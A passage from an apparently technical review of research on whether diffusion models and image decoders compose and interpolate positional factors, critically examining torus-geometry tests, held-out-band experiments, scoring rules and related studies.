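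The participation ratio is a rough measure, however. A Clifford torus would also score 7 if 24% of the variance were spread thinly over many other directions. It can also score below 4 if its two circles have different radii, as the formula in *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement* (2026) allows. When one radius is twice the other, the ratio drops to 2.9. The recurrent network of Cueva and colleagues was a clearer case, with a ratio near 4 and 93% of the variance in its first four components.

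### Orthogonal and parallel planes

The remaining tests concern the directions themselves. Liang and colleagues held x at one of its 32 values and varied y over all its values, and the activity traced a ring. This ring lies mostly in the plane defined by its first two principal components. They repeated this for every x to get 32 planes in which y varies, then swapped the coordinates to get 32 planes in which x varies.

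The orthogonality test measures the angles between the components of two planes. On a Clifford torus, every plane in which x varies is at 90 degrees to every plane in which y varies. This is impossible on an ordinary torus, because two such planes in three dimensions always share a direction.

The parallelism test measures how much of one plane lies outside another. Let $h$ be one of the two components of the first ring, scaled to length 1, and let the columns of the matrix $P$ be the two components of the second. Then $PP^{\mathsf T}h$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the second plane, and the residual is the squared length of what is left:

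$$r=\lVert h-PP^{\mathsf T}h\rVert^2$$

The residual is 0 if the planes are parallel and 1 if they are orthogonal. On a Clifford torus, y varies in the same plane for every x, so the residual between the planes for any two values of x is 0.

In the diffusion model, the planes for x and the planes for y were mostly orthogonal, as on a Clifford torus. Planes for the same coordinate should be parallel on either torus, but Liang and colleagues describe them as almost orthogonal. They concluded that the network encodes different values of x in nearly orthogonal directions, and does the same for y, much as if each value were a separate category that overlaps somewhat with its neighbours. They call this a *hyper-factorized representation*, and it would explain why the participation ratio stayed above 4.

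### How firmly the tests support the hyper-factorized reading

"Almost orthogonal" probably overstates the result. Liang and colleagues report that the same-coordinate results closely resemble those for the x-planes and y-planes of an ordinary torus. The torus planes share one direction and are at right angles in the other, so their average residual is exactly 0.5. If the network's results are close to that, its planes are about halfway between parallel and orthogonal.

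Liang and colleagues' conclusion also does not follow directly from what the test compares. Their "x-on-x" test compares two planes, $S(\text{fix }x_1)$ and $S(\text{fix }x_2)$, in each of which $y$ varies. Suppose the network's activity is a sum, $a(x)+b(y)$. Changing $x$ then shifts the ring traced by $y$ without turning it, so the planes stay parallel even if every value of $x$ has its own orthogonal direction. If the planes turn, the direction in which the network encodes $y$ depends on $x$, which is a form of coupling.

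The exception is when y has 31 equally strong directions, so that small amounts of noise determine which two components come first. Two planes picked at random from 31 dimensions have an average residual of about 0.94. But this explanation is unlikely here because the network has a participation ratio of 7 and four prominent components.

Cueva and colleagues had already found rotated planes but interpreted them differently. In one variant of their experiment, the recurrent network also had to report which way the second line was rotated relative to the first, and they added noise to its memory during training. Its reports of the two orientations then became correlated and shifted away from each other. The planes for the two lines remained nearly orthogonal, but those for different values of the same line were no longer parallel. They attributed this distortion to the interaction between the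 two lines.

A partly coupled code could produce the diffusion model's results. A simple example consists of the four numbers of the Clifford torus and their four cross products, $\cos x\cos y$, $\cos x\sin y$, $\sin x\cos y$ and $\sin x\sin y$. The products account for a third of the total variance. The table compares this code with the others. The residuals are averages over all pairs of different values on a 32 by 32 grid.

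| Code | Participation ratio | Residual between x-planes and y-planes | Residual between planes for the same coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary torus ($R=2$, $r=1$) | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0 for x, 0.3 for y |
| Clifford torus | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clifford torus plus four products | 7.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A separate direction for every value | 62 | 1 | 0, or about 0.9 with slight noise |
| The wrapped bump images, pixel by pixel | about 80 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
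| Trained network | about 7 | near the Clifford torus | about 0.5, if the resemblance is close |

The code with products comes close to the network on all three measures. This does not establish that the network uses such a code, but Liang and colleagues' tests cannot rule it out because they compared the network only with the two ideal tori. The bottom two rows also show that orthogonality between x-planes and y-planes is weak evidence of factorization, since even the pixels of the bump images pass that test.

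Products of x and y would be unsurprising in this layer, because a bump is the product of a bell curve in x and one in y. Liang and colleagues recorded the activity at the last step of generation, when the bump is already visible in the network's input, so the activity could simply reflect the finished picture. They add that recordings from other steps did not look noticeably different, which is evidence against that explanation if those steps included early, noisy ones.

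Even a category-like code is not necessarily factorized. Luttrell (2018), in *Self-Organised Factorial Encoding of a Toroidal Manifold*, found two types of optimal solution for a two-layer network that encodes torus-shaped data as discrete firing events. A joint encoder divides the whole torus into soft-edged regions, while a factorial encoder divides each of its two circles separately. With 32 divisions per coordinate, the joint encoder needs 1,024 categories and the factorial encoder needs 64. The factorial encoder does better when the network is small and the number of observed events is large.

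### What the geometry predicts

If x and y occupy nearly orthogonal directions, the network's later layers can read x without interference from y, so the model should be good at composition.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) later gave this argument some support and made the conditions more exact. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh considered a linear readout that is trained on some combinations of concepts and must recognise all the others. For concepts with two values each, and under standard training, they proved that the internal code must be a sum of one part per concept, with the directions for different concepts orthogonal. They also assumed that the readout's predictions stay the same whichever valid set of combinations it is trained on.

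The diffusion model appears to meet the orthogonality condition, but its turned planes suggest that its code is not a pure sum. The theory is about recognising images, so it is only a rough guide to generating them. A code that is mostly a sum, with some products mixed in, could still support much composition, because later layers could use the part where x and y are separate.

The prediction is less favourable for interpolation. On a Clifford torus, an unseen column lies on the arc between its trained neighbours, in the same plane as all the other columns. If the later layers respond smoothly to positions in that plane, they should place the line or bump between the trained positions. In a hyper-factorized code, an unseen column has a largely separate direction that training has never connected to any picture, so the model can use only the overlap between that direction and those of neighbouring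 columns. The model should therefore manage a gap of one column and do worse as the gap widens. Liang and colleagues use this reasoning to explain the limited interpolation in their behavioural experiments.

This prediction depends on whether the network represents different values of x as different directions, which the x-on-x test does not measure directly. A more direct test would average the activity over all rows for each column and compare the 32 averages. If the averages formed a circle in one plane, the code for x would be continuous, and poor interpolation would have to have another cause, perhaps in the layers that turn the code into pixels.

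### Coupled learning and separate codes

Months earlier, the same group had suggested that the representation might be coupled, because x and y improved together in a network trained on unequally spaced positions. The two results conflict only partly, since x and y could be learned together and still end up encoded separately. Liang's MIT thesis presents both results and describes the final representation as factorized and "semi-continuous".

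The R-squared scores that Liang and colleagues reported in the workshop study cannot show whether a representation is factorized, because a factorized sheet and a coupled one can both score well. The torus tests are better evidence about the final code, and they are evidence against the claim that plain diffusion models cannot learn separate representations at all.

The weaker suggestion, that the representation is coupled to some degree, remains open. If the turned planes do reflect products of x and y, the network's code is partly coupled even at the end of training, and the two papers disagree less than their wording implies. Unequal spacing itself may also produce a more coupled code. Testing this would require running the torus tests on networks trained with unequal spacing, which neither paper did.

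The NeurIPS paper does track the test results during training. For each checkpoint, Liang and colleagues calculated the distance between the network's distribution of results and those of the two ideal tori. They caution that the early comparisons mean less, because the activity may not yet form a torus. The distances are therefore weak evidence of whether the network separates x from y before, while or after it learns to place the bump.

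### One layer of one kind of network

All this evidence comes from one U-Net design, and the geometric results come from one trained model. Liang and colleagues expected similar codes for all their bump datasets, but they did not repeat the tests on an unwrapped canvas, where the sheet would again be ambiguous. They also did not test crossed stripes, the images used for their main behavioural results. A crossed-stripes image is a sum of one part for x and one for y, so a network trained on them may well have a code with fewer products than one trained on bumps.

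They also read out only layer 4, and the results could differ at other layers. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) later found in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* that the separation between x and y declined with depth in image decoders.

The positional encodings of x and y occupy different entries of the condition vector, so the two coordinates lie in orthogonal subspaces before training. Such encodings normally consist of sines and cosines at several wavelengths, which use more than two dimensions per coordinate. The input could therefore account for the orthogonality of x and y and for some of the dimensions beyond four. In the recurrent network of Cueva and colleagues, by contrast, both orientations entered through the same connections at different times, so the network had to learn to keep them in separate subspaces.

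The torus itself is harder to trace to the condition. Liang and colleagues do not mention changing the positional encoding for the wrapped canvas, and an ordinary encoding gives columns 1 and 32 quite different codes. If they kept the ordinary encoding, the network must have learned from the images that the two edges meet.

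## 2024: new combinations succeed where unseen values fail

The geometry of the trained network suggests it should be good at new combinations and poor at unseen values. Liang and colleagues tested both predictions in one experiment. They trained models on images of crossed stripes, leaving out every image with a vertical line between x = 13 and x = 19 or a horizontal line between y = 13 and y = 19. The missing images form a cross on the grid of positions.

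In the vertical arm of the cross, at positions such as (16, 5), x is unseen and y is familiar. In the horizontal arm, at positions such as (5, 16), x is familiar and y is unseen. Both are unseen in the centre, around (16, 16). The cross covers 399 of the 1,024 whole-number positions, 175 in each arm and 49 in the centre, which leaves four blocks in the corners of the grid for training.

Liang and colleagues made the band about six pixels wide because a blurred line is roughly that wide. At the standard spacing of 0.1, the vertical lines in the training data closest to x = 16 are at 12.9 and 19.1, and both have faded to 9% of their full darkness by column 16.

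### Four possible outcomes

The researchers scored x and y separately in each part of the cross. They set out in advance what they expected from a model with each combination of abilities:

| What the model can do | Vertical arm (x unseen) | Horizontal arm (y unseen) | Centre (both unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither compose nor interpolate | low accuracy | low accuracy | low accuracy |
| Interpolate only | high accuracy | high accuracy | high accuracy |
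| Compose only | y right, x wrong | x right, y wrong | both wrong |
| Compose and interpolate | high accuracy | high accuracy | high accuracy |

Liang and colleagues point out that high accuracy everywhere would not show whether the model can compose, since a coupled model that interpolates smoothly would score just as well.

### Three training sets

The crossed-stripes model was trained only on the four corner blocks. Its accuracy was high for y and low for x in the vertical arm, and high for x and low for y in the horizontal arm. Both accuracies were low in the centre. A typical image for (16, 5) therefore has a horizontal line at y = 5 but no vertical line at x = 16. One cannot tell from the accuracies whether the vertical line is missing, doubled, or drawn in a column that appeared in the training images.

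For the other models, Liang and colleagues needed images of single stripes that were still labeled with two coordinates. They let the position labels range over a 44 by 44 square but showed only a 32 by 32 part of it in the image. When a label placed the horizontal stripe outside that part, the image contained only the vertical stripe. These single stripes covered all values of x and y, including those in the band.

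The mixed model was trained on the crossed stripes from the corner blocks plus the single stripes. Its training set therefore included images with a vertical line at x = 16 and images with a horizontal line at y = 5, but none with both. The model was highly accurate for both coordinates throughout the cross, so its typical image for (16, 5) has both lines in the correct positions.

The single-stripe model was trained only on images of one stripe. It reached what Liang and colleagues call respectable accuracy for y across the test region, but did not get x right in the same images. When asked for a crossing, it tended to draw one stripe in the correct place and omit the other. For (16, 5), it usually drew only a horizontal line at y = 5. Its training data gave no evidence that an image could contain both lines.

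Liang and colleagues concluded that the model composes but does not interpolate. The mixed model's training data differed from the crossed-stripes model's only in the added single stripes, which were enough to correct the errors. The crossed-stripes model failed because its training data lacked certain values, which the mixed model could combine after training on them separately. The single-stripe model's failure shows that training must also include some combined examples. Later studies examined how many are needed.

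### What recall alone would produce

The crossed-stripes model is weaker evidence of composition than it appears, because the nearest-value baseline gives the same pattern. The trained images closest to (16, 5) are at (12.9, 5) and (19.1, 5). A rule that returns either of them gets y right and x wrong, and for (5, 16) the same rule gets x right and y wrong. For (16, 16), the closest trained images are at the inner corners of the four blocks, such as (12.9, 12.9), so both coordinates are wrong. A coupled network that recalled its nearest training image would therefore look like one that composes but cannot interpolate.

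The mixed model is much better evidence. No crossed-stripes image near (16, 5) has a vertical line at x = 16, so reproducing the nearest training image of either kind would give the wrong picture. To draw (16, 16), the model must cross two lines that appeared in training almost entirely in single-stripe images.

Some images meant to show a single stripe also show part of a crossing, because a line placed just outside the canvas can leave some of its blur inside. Liang and colleagues removed these images for the single-stripe model but don't describe doing so for the mixed model. The images may matter, because in a separate run, including them was enough for a model trained on single stripes to learn to cross lines elsewhere in the picture.

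Crossed stripes are also an easy case, because a model can get them right by drawing the two stripes independently and adding them. Adding two stripes does not produce a bump. When Liang and colleagues replaced the crossed stripes in the mixed training set with bumps, the model drew bumps in the cross with up to 70% accuracy, so it can learn a rule other than addition, though less reliably.

### Square holes

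To test composition alone, Liang and colleagues removed a square of $W$ by $W$ pixels from the centre or a corner of the grid and varied $W$. They did this for both bumps and crossed stripes.

With crossed stripes, accuracy stayed relatively high at every hole width tested, whether the hole was in the centre or the corner. With bumps, accuracy fell slowly as the central hole grew and quickly as the corner hole grew.

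The formula for crossed stripes helps to explain the difference. Let $D(a,b)$ be the darkness of the image with lines at $x=a$ and $y=b$. If the corner hole covers columns and rows 25 to 32, the missing image at (28, 28) is an exact combination of three training images:

$$D(28,28)=D(28,5)+D(5,28)-D(5,5)$$

Training also includes vertical and horizontal lines that pass through the corner, so the network has already drawn dark pixels there. For bumps, no such sum gives the missing image, and no bump in the training set is close enough to (28, 28) to darken that pixel by more than about 9%.

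The faster decline in the corner may not say much about how the network composes, because positions in the corner are also farther from the training data. On average, a position in the corner hole is twice as far from the nearest trained position as one in a central hole of the same size. This affects the nearest-value baseline too. Treating positions as continuous and allowing an error of just under one pixel, the baseline is correct for a share

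$$1-\left(\frac{W-2}{W}\right)^2 \text{ in the centre and } 1-\left(\frac{W-1}{W}\right)^2 \text{ in the corner}$$

of the hole, for $W$ of at least 2. With a hole six pixels wide, these shares are 56% and 31%. Recall would therefore also produce a slow fall in the centre and a faster one in the corner, as with the bumps. The steady accuracy on crossed stripes is harder to explain by recall, so the case for composition rests mainly on images that are sums of their parts. That is a narrower result than the paper's general statement that models compose well, and it sits awkwardly with the geometric evidence for separate codes, which came from a network trained on bumps.

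### The width of the gap

One section of the NeurIPS paper is headed "Models can compose but not interpolate", but the experiment behind it tests only a gap about six pixels wide, which is nearly a fifth of the canvas and, at the standard spacing, about 60 consecutive missing values. A model that fails to fill this gap might still draw x = 16 correctly after training at 15 and 17. In the abstract, Liang and colleagues more cautiously describe a "limited ability to interpolate". Later work on closely spaced grids found that models often correctly draw missing values between near neighbours.

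Liang and colleagues also varied the width of the gap by removing vertical bands of different widths from the middle of the crossed-stripes data and training a separate model for each. Accuracy inside the gap fell gradually as the gap widened. The network's internal map, which they showed for widths of 1.0, 3.5 and 8.0 pixels, also became more disconnected. They attribute the fall in accuracy to the limited overlap between the codes for different positions.

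The gradual fall does not show that the models interpolated, because the nearest-value baseline also falls gradually. The baseline is less than one pixel off only within the outermost pixel on each side of the band, so for a band of width $w$ it is right at most $2/w$ of the time (always, if $w$ is below 2). That is 57% at 3.5 pixels, 33% at six and 25% at eight. A model that interpolates should stay above this curve. The average error in pixels at the middle of the band, where the baseline's error is largest, would be a better measure.

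The encoding of the condition may cause part of the failure. In the usual positional encoding, the fastest pair of sine and cosine waves repeats every $2\pi$, or about 6.3 pixels, which is almost exactly the band's width. That pair encodes x = 12.9 and x = 19.1 as similar angles, 19 and 14 degrees, but x = 16 as 197 degrees, nearly opposite both. The slower waves still place 16 between its neighbours, but the fast pair gives it the same code as columns 9.7 and 22.3. If Liang and colleagues used these wavelengths, the model had to learn how much to rely on each pair of waves, and some of its errors may reflect the encoding more than a general inability to interpolate.

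### How the scoring treats failed images

When an image has no crossing or more than one, the scoring uses the centroid, the average position of the image's contents, instead of the darkest pixel. The centroid of a failed image often lies near the middle of the canvas, at about (16.5, 16.5). This point is inside the test region, so a failed image can count as a success. Liang and colleagues do not discuss this problem, which one sees only by applying their rule to the images that a failing model is likely to draw.

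An almost blank image has its centroid near (16.5, 16.5), so x counts as correct if the requested column was 16 or 17, two of the seven whole-number columns in the band. Both coordinates count as correct at four of the 49 positions in the centre. A worse case is an image with only a horizontal line at y = 5. If the program weights the centroid by darkness, the centroid lands at (16.5, 5), and the image passes both tests for (16, 5) although it has no vertical line.

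The centroid fallback probably did not create the main result. For most failed images in the vertical arm, the centroid pulls both coordinates towards the middle, which makes x look right and y look wrong. For example, a crossed-stripes image with its lines exactly at (16, 5) has a centroid of about (16.3, 10.8), because each line's darkness is spread along the whole canvas. Liang and colleagues found the reverse, with y right and x wrong, so the darkest pixel must have decided most scores there. In the centre, the fallback could only have raised accuracy, which was low anyway. It matters more for narrow bands in the middle of the canvas, where columns 16 and 17 may make up most or all of the test region and an image with a missing line could be scored as successful interpolation.

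Rounding has the opposite effect and can fail an image that is nearly correct. The darkest pixel always has whole-number coordinates, so when the requested coordinates are also whole numbers, it must match them exactly to be less than one pixel off. If a model draws the line at x = 15.4 when asked for 16, it is off by only 0.6 pixels, but the image fails because its darkest pixel is in column 15. Some of the failures inside the band may be near misses of this kind. Reporting the distance between the drawn and requested lines, and separately counting images that lack a single crossing, would have avoided both problems.

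### Unseen middle values under guidance

A study published a few months before the NeurIPS paper seems to contradict it. Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, trained diffusion models only on extreme values of a factor and got them to generate intermediate ones. (DDPMs are denoising diffusion probabilistic models, the ordinary kind that Liang and colleagues also used.)

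Their cleanest test resembles the bump experiments. Each training image was 64 by 64 pixels and showed one white circle, two pixels in radius, on a black background. The circle's centre always lay in the left or right fifth of the canvas, which left a gap of about 38 pixels. Over ten runs, an average of 78% of the generated images had their circle in the gap, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. About another 4% had either no circle or two circles.

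The model had no condition, however, so nobody could ask it for a particular position. Deschenaux and colleagues steered it with a separate classifier, a network that they trained on noisy versions of the same images to tell left from right. Such a classifier can push each denoising step towards the class the user wants. They pushed towards both classes at once. If $q(x)$ is the classifier's probability that image $x$ belongs to the right-hand class, the procedure aims to sample from

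$$p_{\text{guided}}(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,\big[q(x)\,(1-q(x))\big]^{\lambda}$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution the diffusion model learned and $\lambda$, which they set to 30, is the strength of the guidance. The bracket is largest at $q=0.5$, so the procedure favours images that the classifier cannot assign to either side. The preference is strong: relative to an image at $q=0.5$, the factor is about 0.29 at $q=0.6$ and less than one in a trillion at $q=0.9$.

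The result shows that a diffusion network can draw a circle where it never saw one, but not that it can place the circle at a requested position there. Any circle in the 38-pixel gap counted as a success, even one just past the edge, and the classifier pushed circles towards the middle. The success rate depended considerably on how the classifier behaved in the gap. In one comparison, 73% of the circles landed in the gap with an ordinary classifier, and slightly more than 90% did with one that used spectral normalization, which keeps a network's output from changing too abruptly. Spectral normalization did not help reliably, since its average over repeated runs was 75%, with a larger spread.

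The two studies are therefore compatible. Liang and colleagues found that a model could not convert an unseen number into the right position across a gap of six pixels. Deschenaux and colleagues bypassed that conversion and found that the network could still produce the image. Together, the results suggest that converting the condition into a position is harder for the model than drawing at an unfamiliar position. The studies used different architectures and images, so a direct test would apply the kind of guidance Deschenaux and colleagues used to a model trained with the six-pixel band held out.

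Deschenaux and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on about 60,000 photographs of faces, chosen to be either clearly smiling or clearly not smiling. They had a separate classifier rate 10,000 generated faces from not smiling to smiling, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the ratings were from evenly spread (0 means perfectly even). The divergence was 3.5 without guidance, slightly higher than the 3.17 of the training pictures, and 0.61 with guidance towards both classes. Stronger guidance lowered it to 0.19 but produced more images with visible flaws. Experiments on age and hair colour gave similar results.

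Without guidance, the models generated images close to the extremes. Of 10,000 faces from the model trained on blond and black hair, only 28 received an intermediate rating, and most of those had brown hair. Zhao and colleagues had similarly found that models trained on pies with 30% and 90% red generated none in the wide gap between those values.

The face results are less secure than the circle results. A photograph has no exact smile value, and its rating can be intermediate for other reasons. For example, blond hair looks darker in poor light. Some mild smiles may also have entered the training data. To exclude them, Deschenaux and colleagues required five classifiers to agree confidently on each picture. They estimated that only a few mild smiles would remain, but the estimate assumes that the classifiers make independent mistakes, and classifiers trained on similar pictures are likely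 to misjudge the same ones. The circle data cannot be contaminated in this way, because a formula fixes every position.

Deschenaux and colleagues also saw intermediate values when they used a transformer denoiser, and when they trained on rescaled objects from only the smallest and largest fifths of the sizes. Their models struggled to generate rotations of three-dimensional objects between the extremes. The method also could not reliably confine its output to a narrow range of values, such as one precise skin tone, which is closer to the task in the band experiment.

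## 2025: why separate inputs are not enough for new combinations

The 2024 evidence for composition came mainly from crossed stripes. Bumps had proved harder, even though a network trained on them encoded x and y in nearly orthogonal directions. Liang and colleagues returned to bumps in a study published in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Their conclusion was the title of their preprint, *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations*.

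This study used a decoder instead of a diffusion model. A decoder is a network that turns two coordinates into an image in a single pass, without noise or timesteps. If it fails on a new combination, the cause must be how it converts coordinates into pixels.

### The decoder and its inputs

The main decoder had four convolutional layers, which compute each value from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer and use the same weights everywhere in the image. Together, the layers had about 315,000 weights and enlarged a 7 by 7 grid to a 28 by 28 image. Training minimised the squared error between the drawn bump and the correct one. Liang and colleagues also trained a fully connected decoder of similar size and got similar results.

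Each coordinate had its own input units, so the inputs were factorized by construction. The simplest encoding gave each coordinate as a single number. The one-hot encoding used 28 units per coordinate and switched on only the unit for the requested value. The bump encoding also used 28 units, but activated them in a bell curve centred on the value, so neighbouring values had similar codes. The fourth encoding was positional. Liang and colleagues included codes with many units partly because of the objection in *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) that the negative studies by Montero, Xu and their colleagues tested only codes with one number per factor.

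The training data left out a square in the middle of the canvas but still included every row and column, as in the composition test described at the start. With all four encodings, the decoder drew bumps correctly outside the square and failed inside it, often producing several bumps. The encodings differed in how well the decoder worked near the training data, but none solved the problem. Liang and colleagues show the images for the single-number and bump encodings, and only report the failure for the other two.

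So the decoder failed even on the easier kind of hole. Montero and colleagues' ground-truth decoder had also failed on new combinations, and the result with bumps shows that such failures can occur without mixing categories and continuous factors.

### Drawing one picture for x and another for y

The misplaced bumps tended to line up with the requested column or row, as if the decoder had looked up x and y separately and drawn something for each.

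To test this, Liang and colleagues gave a decoder with bump encoding the code for the requested x together with the average of all the y codes in the training set. This average is spread over all the y units and so says almost nothing about the row. The resulting image is roughly what the network draws for that x alone. They did the same for y, with an averaged x. If $D$ is the decoder's output and a bar marks an average, they found that

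$$D(x,y)\approx D(x,\bar y)+D(\bar x,y)$$

for pairs inside the hole. They call this superposition: the decoder adds up its responses to trained images that share the requested x or the requested y. The averaged inputs never occur in training either, so the equation describes how the network behaves on unusual inputs, and doesn't directly reveal which training images it draws on.

For that, they used a kernel, a function that gives the similarity between two requests. Let $\kappa_x$ be 1 if the requests have the same x and 0 otherwise, and define $\kappa_y$ in the same way. The kernel they propose is

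$$K=\kappa_x+\kappa_y-\kappa_x\kappa_y$$

It equals 1 if the requests share a column or a row or both, which is the logical operation OR. For the unseen request (16, 16), it gives:

| Training image | $\kappa_x$ | $\kappa_y$ | OR kernel | Product $\kappa_x\kappa_y$ (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 5) | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| (3, 16) | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| (3, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

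The last column describes a network that stores each pair as a separate item. Such a network has no match for (16, 16), so it has nothing to draw. Under the OR kernel, every training image in column 16 or row 16 counts equally. If the hole covers columns 13–18 and rows 13–18, the request matches 22 training images in its column and 22 in its row, and each has a weight of 1/44 after normalization.

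An equal superposition of those 44 bumps would form a cross along the correct column and row, with a gap in the middle because none of them lies inside the hole. With bumps of the width used in 2024, the requested point would be only about 8% as dark as the arms of the cross. Real decoders seem to use only some of the matching images, which would explain why they draw a few separate bumps.

Liang and colleagues compared the OR kernel with the measured pixel overlap between images generated inside and outside the hole, and the two patterns looked alike. The comparison was by eye, but it rules out correct composition, because a correct bump at (16, 16) would have almost no overlap with a bump at (16, 5), where the OR kernel predicts a match. The pattern was clearer for the bump encoding than for the single-number encoding.

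Superposition also helps explain the 2024 results. If a network adds a picture for x to a picture for y, it will draw crossed stripes correctly, because they are a sum, but not bumps, which are a product. Liang and colleagues propose measuring a composition's complexity by the number of product terms it needs. By that measure, a bump is simpler than crossed stripes because it needs one term rather than two, so the simplicity of the formula does not predict which is easier for the network to draw.

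The same thing happened when only one factor varied. In an appendix experiment, a convolutional network learned to draw a single handwritten 4 from the sine and cosine of its angle, with no training examples between 160° and 200°. Inside this gap, it drew a faded mixture of the digit at 160° and the digit at 200°, much like a pixel-by-pixel average of the two images. A network that had learned to rotate the digit would have drawn one sharp 4. As in the 2024 failures at wide gaps, a smooth input code was not enough to produce the missing images.

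### Following x and y through the layers

Liang and colleagues also asked what happens to the separate inputs on their way through the decoder. They moved the requested position by a tiny amount in x and measured how the activity of a layer changed, then did the same for y. The two changes are vectors, $f_x$ and $f_y$, which together make up the layer's Jacobian. Their inner products give the *metric tensor*:

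$$g=\begin{pmatrix} f_x\cdot f_x & f_x\cdot f_y\\ f_x\cdot f_y & f_y\cdot f_y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} g_{xx} & g_{xy}\\ g_{xy} & g_{yy}\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries measure how strongly the layer responds to each coordinate. The entry $g_{xy}$ is zero if the two responses are at right angles. From these numbers they computed a factorization score, averaged over positions:

$$F=1-\frac{|g_{xy}|}{g_{xx}+g_{yy}}$$

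They also computed $\sqrt{g_{xx}g_{yy}-g_{xy}^2}$, the area in activity space that corresponds to a small square of positions. If a layer represents all positions evenly, this area is the same everywhere. Large differences mean the layer stretches its map of positions in some places and squeezes it in others.

The factorization score and the accuracy of simple linear readouts of x and y both fell gradually with depth. The factorization score fell more sharply in shallow networks that received only one number per coordinate. Liang and colleagues suggest that these networks distort the map more because they have to expand two numbers into a whole image within a few layers. The area measure became more uneven in deeper layers, especially inside the hole. Liang and colleagues conclude that later layers warp the map and mix the coordinates again.

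Their explanation is that the network has to turn an intact map of inputs into a set of images with a hole in it. This is not quite convincing, because the training inputs have the same hole, so a network could keep the map undistorted and still fit every training image. A safer explanation is that the loss does not constrain the map inside the hole, so the layers can distort it there.

The score measures less than its name suggests. A falling score shows that responses to x and y have started to overlap, but the score cannot fall below 0.5, and it is high whenever the layer responds much more strongly to one coordinate than to the other. If the response to x is ten times as large as the response to y and points in the same direction, the score is still 0.90. The ordinary torus from the 2024 analysis, which used it as the example of a coupled representation, would score 1 because its two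 circles cross at right angles everywhere. Correct bumps and crossed stripes also both score 1, at least away from the edges of the canvas, so a high score does not show that the network will draw the right picture.

Two of the study's results also cast doubt on distortion as the main cause. Fully connected decoders also failed, but their maps were distorted in the opposite way inside the hole. In the rotation experiment, the internal map stayed smooth, but the network still mixed the images at the edges of the gap. Superposition is therefore the more general finding, and distortion may be something that accompanies it.

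### One image-sized filter for each value

If the trouble arises when the network turns abstract coordinates into pixels, specifying that conversion in advance might help. Liang and colleagues built a decoder that stores a 28 by 28 filter for each of the 28 values of x and another for each of the 28 values of y, 56 in total. For an input such as (16, 16), the network retrieves the filters for x = 16 and y = 16, stacks them, and passes them through convolutional layers that produce the image.

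The natural filter for x = 16 is a vertical stripe in column 16. Given a vertical and a horizontal stripe, the remaining layers only have to darken the pixels where they cross. For example, if each stripe has the value 1 and the rest of the canvas 0, a layer can add the two filters, subtract 1 and set negative values to zero, which leaves only the crossing. Convolutional layers use the same weights at every position, so if they learn this operation outside the hole, it works inside the hole too.

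The architecture alone did not produce such filters. No training image has a bump in column 16 between rows 13 and 18, so the data give the network no reason to continue the stripe through those rows, and without further constraints the pattern broke up inside the hole. Liang and colleagues therefore wrote each filter as a sum of $r$ simple patterns,

$$W=\sum_{n=1}^{r}\lambda_n\,v_n u_n^{\mathsf T}$$

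where $v_n$ gives a profile down the rows, $u_n$ a profile across the columns, and $\lambda_n$ the strength of the pattern. The number of patterns needed is the filter's rank. They then added two penalties to the loss. The first is an entropy, computed from each pattern's share of the total squared strength, $p_n=\lambda_n^2/\sum_m\lambda_m^2$:

$$L_{\text{ent}}=-\eta_1\sum_n p_n\ln p_n$$

Two equally strong patterns give an entropy of 0.69. If one of them has 99% of the total, this drops to 0.06. The penalty therefore favours filters that consist mostly of one pattern. The second penalty adds up how much the profiles vary along their length:

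$$L_{\text{var}}=\eta_2\sum_n\left[\operatorname{Var}(v_n)+\operatorname{Var}(u_n)\right]$$

The constants $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set how much each penalty counts. Liang and colleagues trained many networks with neither penalty, with one of them, and with both:

| Penalties | Error on trained positions | Error inside the hole |
|---|---|---|
| None | lowest | highest |
| Entropy only | – | slightly better than with none |
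| Variance only | raised | much better |
| Both | low | lowest |

The rank of the filters suggests why the entropy penalty has so little effect by itself. A stripe is the product of a bell curve across the columns and a constant profile down the rows, while a bump is the product of two bell curves. Both therefore have rank 1, and the entropy penalty is the same for each. The variance penalty is higher for a bump because both of its profiles vary, whereas only one of a stripe's does. If the profiles have equal length and width, the penalty for a bump is twice as large. The variance penalty is also lower for a profile that stays constant through the hole than for one that drops out there. But it penalizes the bell curve that marks the requested column too, which is probably why it made the trained positions less accurate.

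With both penalties, the filters became clean vertical and horizontal bands, the distortion in later layers decreased, and the decoder could fill a missing corner as well as a hole in the middle. A second remedy was to train on separate stripes, which led the early layers to form similar bands.

The filters build in a good deal of prior knowledge. Penalizing variation along rows and columns makes sense when the factors are horizontal and vertical position, but colour and shape have no obvious equivalent. The method also cannot help with unseen values, because a network that never trains on x = 16 gets no information from the images about what that value's filter should contain. Liang and colleagues do not present the method as a universal solution. They propose the more general idea that a network should turn each factor separately into a representation with the same layout as its output.

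### Patches from training images

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, from the same conference, took a different approach to the question of new images. They started from the fact that an unconditional diffusion model that learned its task perfectly on a finite training set could only reproduce training images. At each step, such a model would compare the noisy picture with every training image and move it towards the ones most likely to have produced it. As the picture got closer to one training image, that image would get more weight, until the picture became an exact copy.

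Convolutional networks cannot do this perfectly, for two reasons. They have *locality*, meaning that they compute the update for a pixel from a limited neighbourhood, and *equivariance*, meaning that they treat the same pattern in the same way wherever it appears. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser that satisfies both constraints. In the notation of the earlier formulas, let $x_t[p]$ be the square patch of the noisy image around pixel $p$. The estimate of the clean pixel is

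$$\hat x_0(p)=\sum_{q} w_q\,q_{\text{centre}},\qquad w_q\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t[p]-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,q\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

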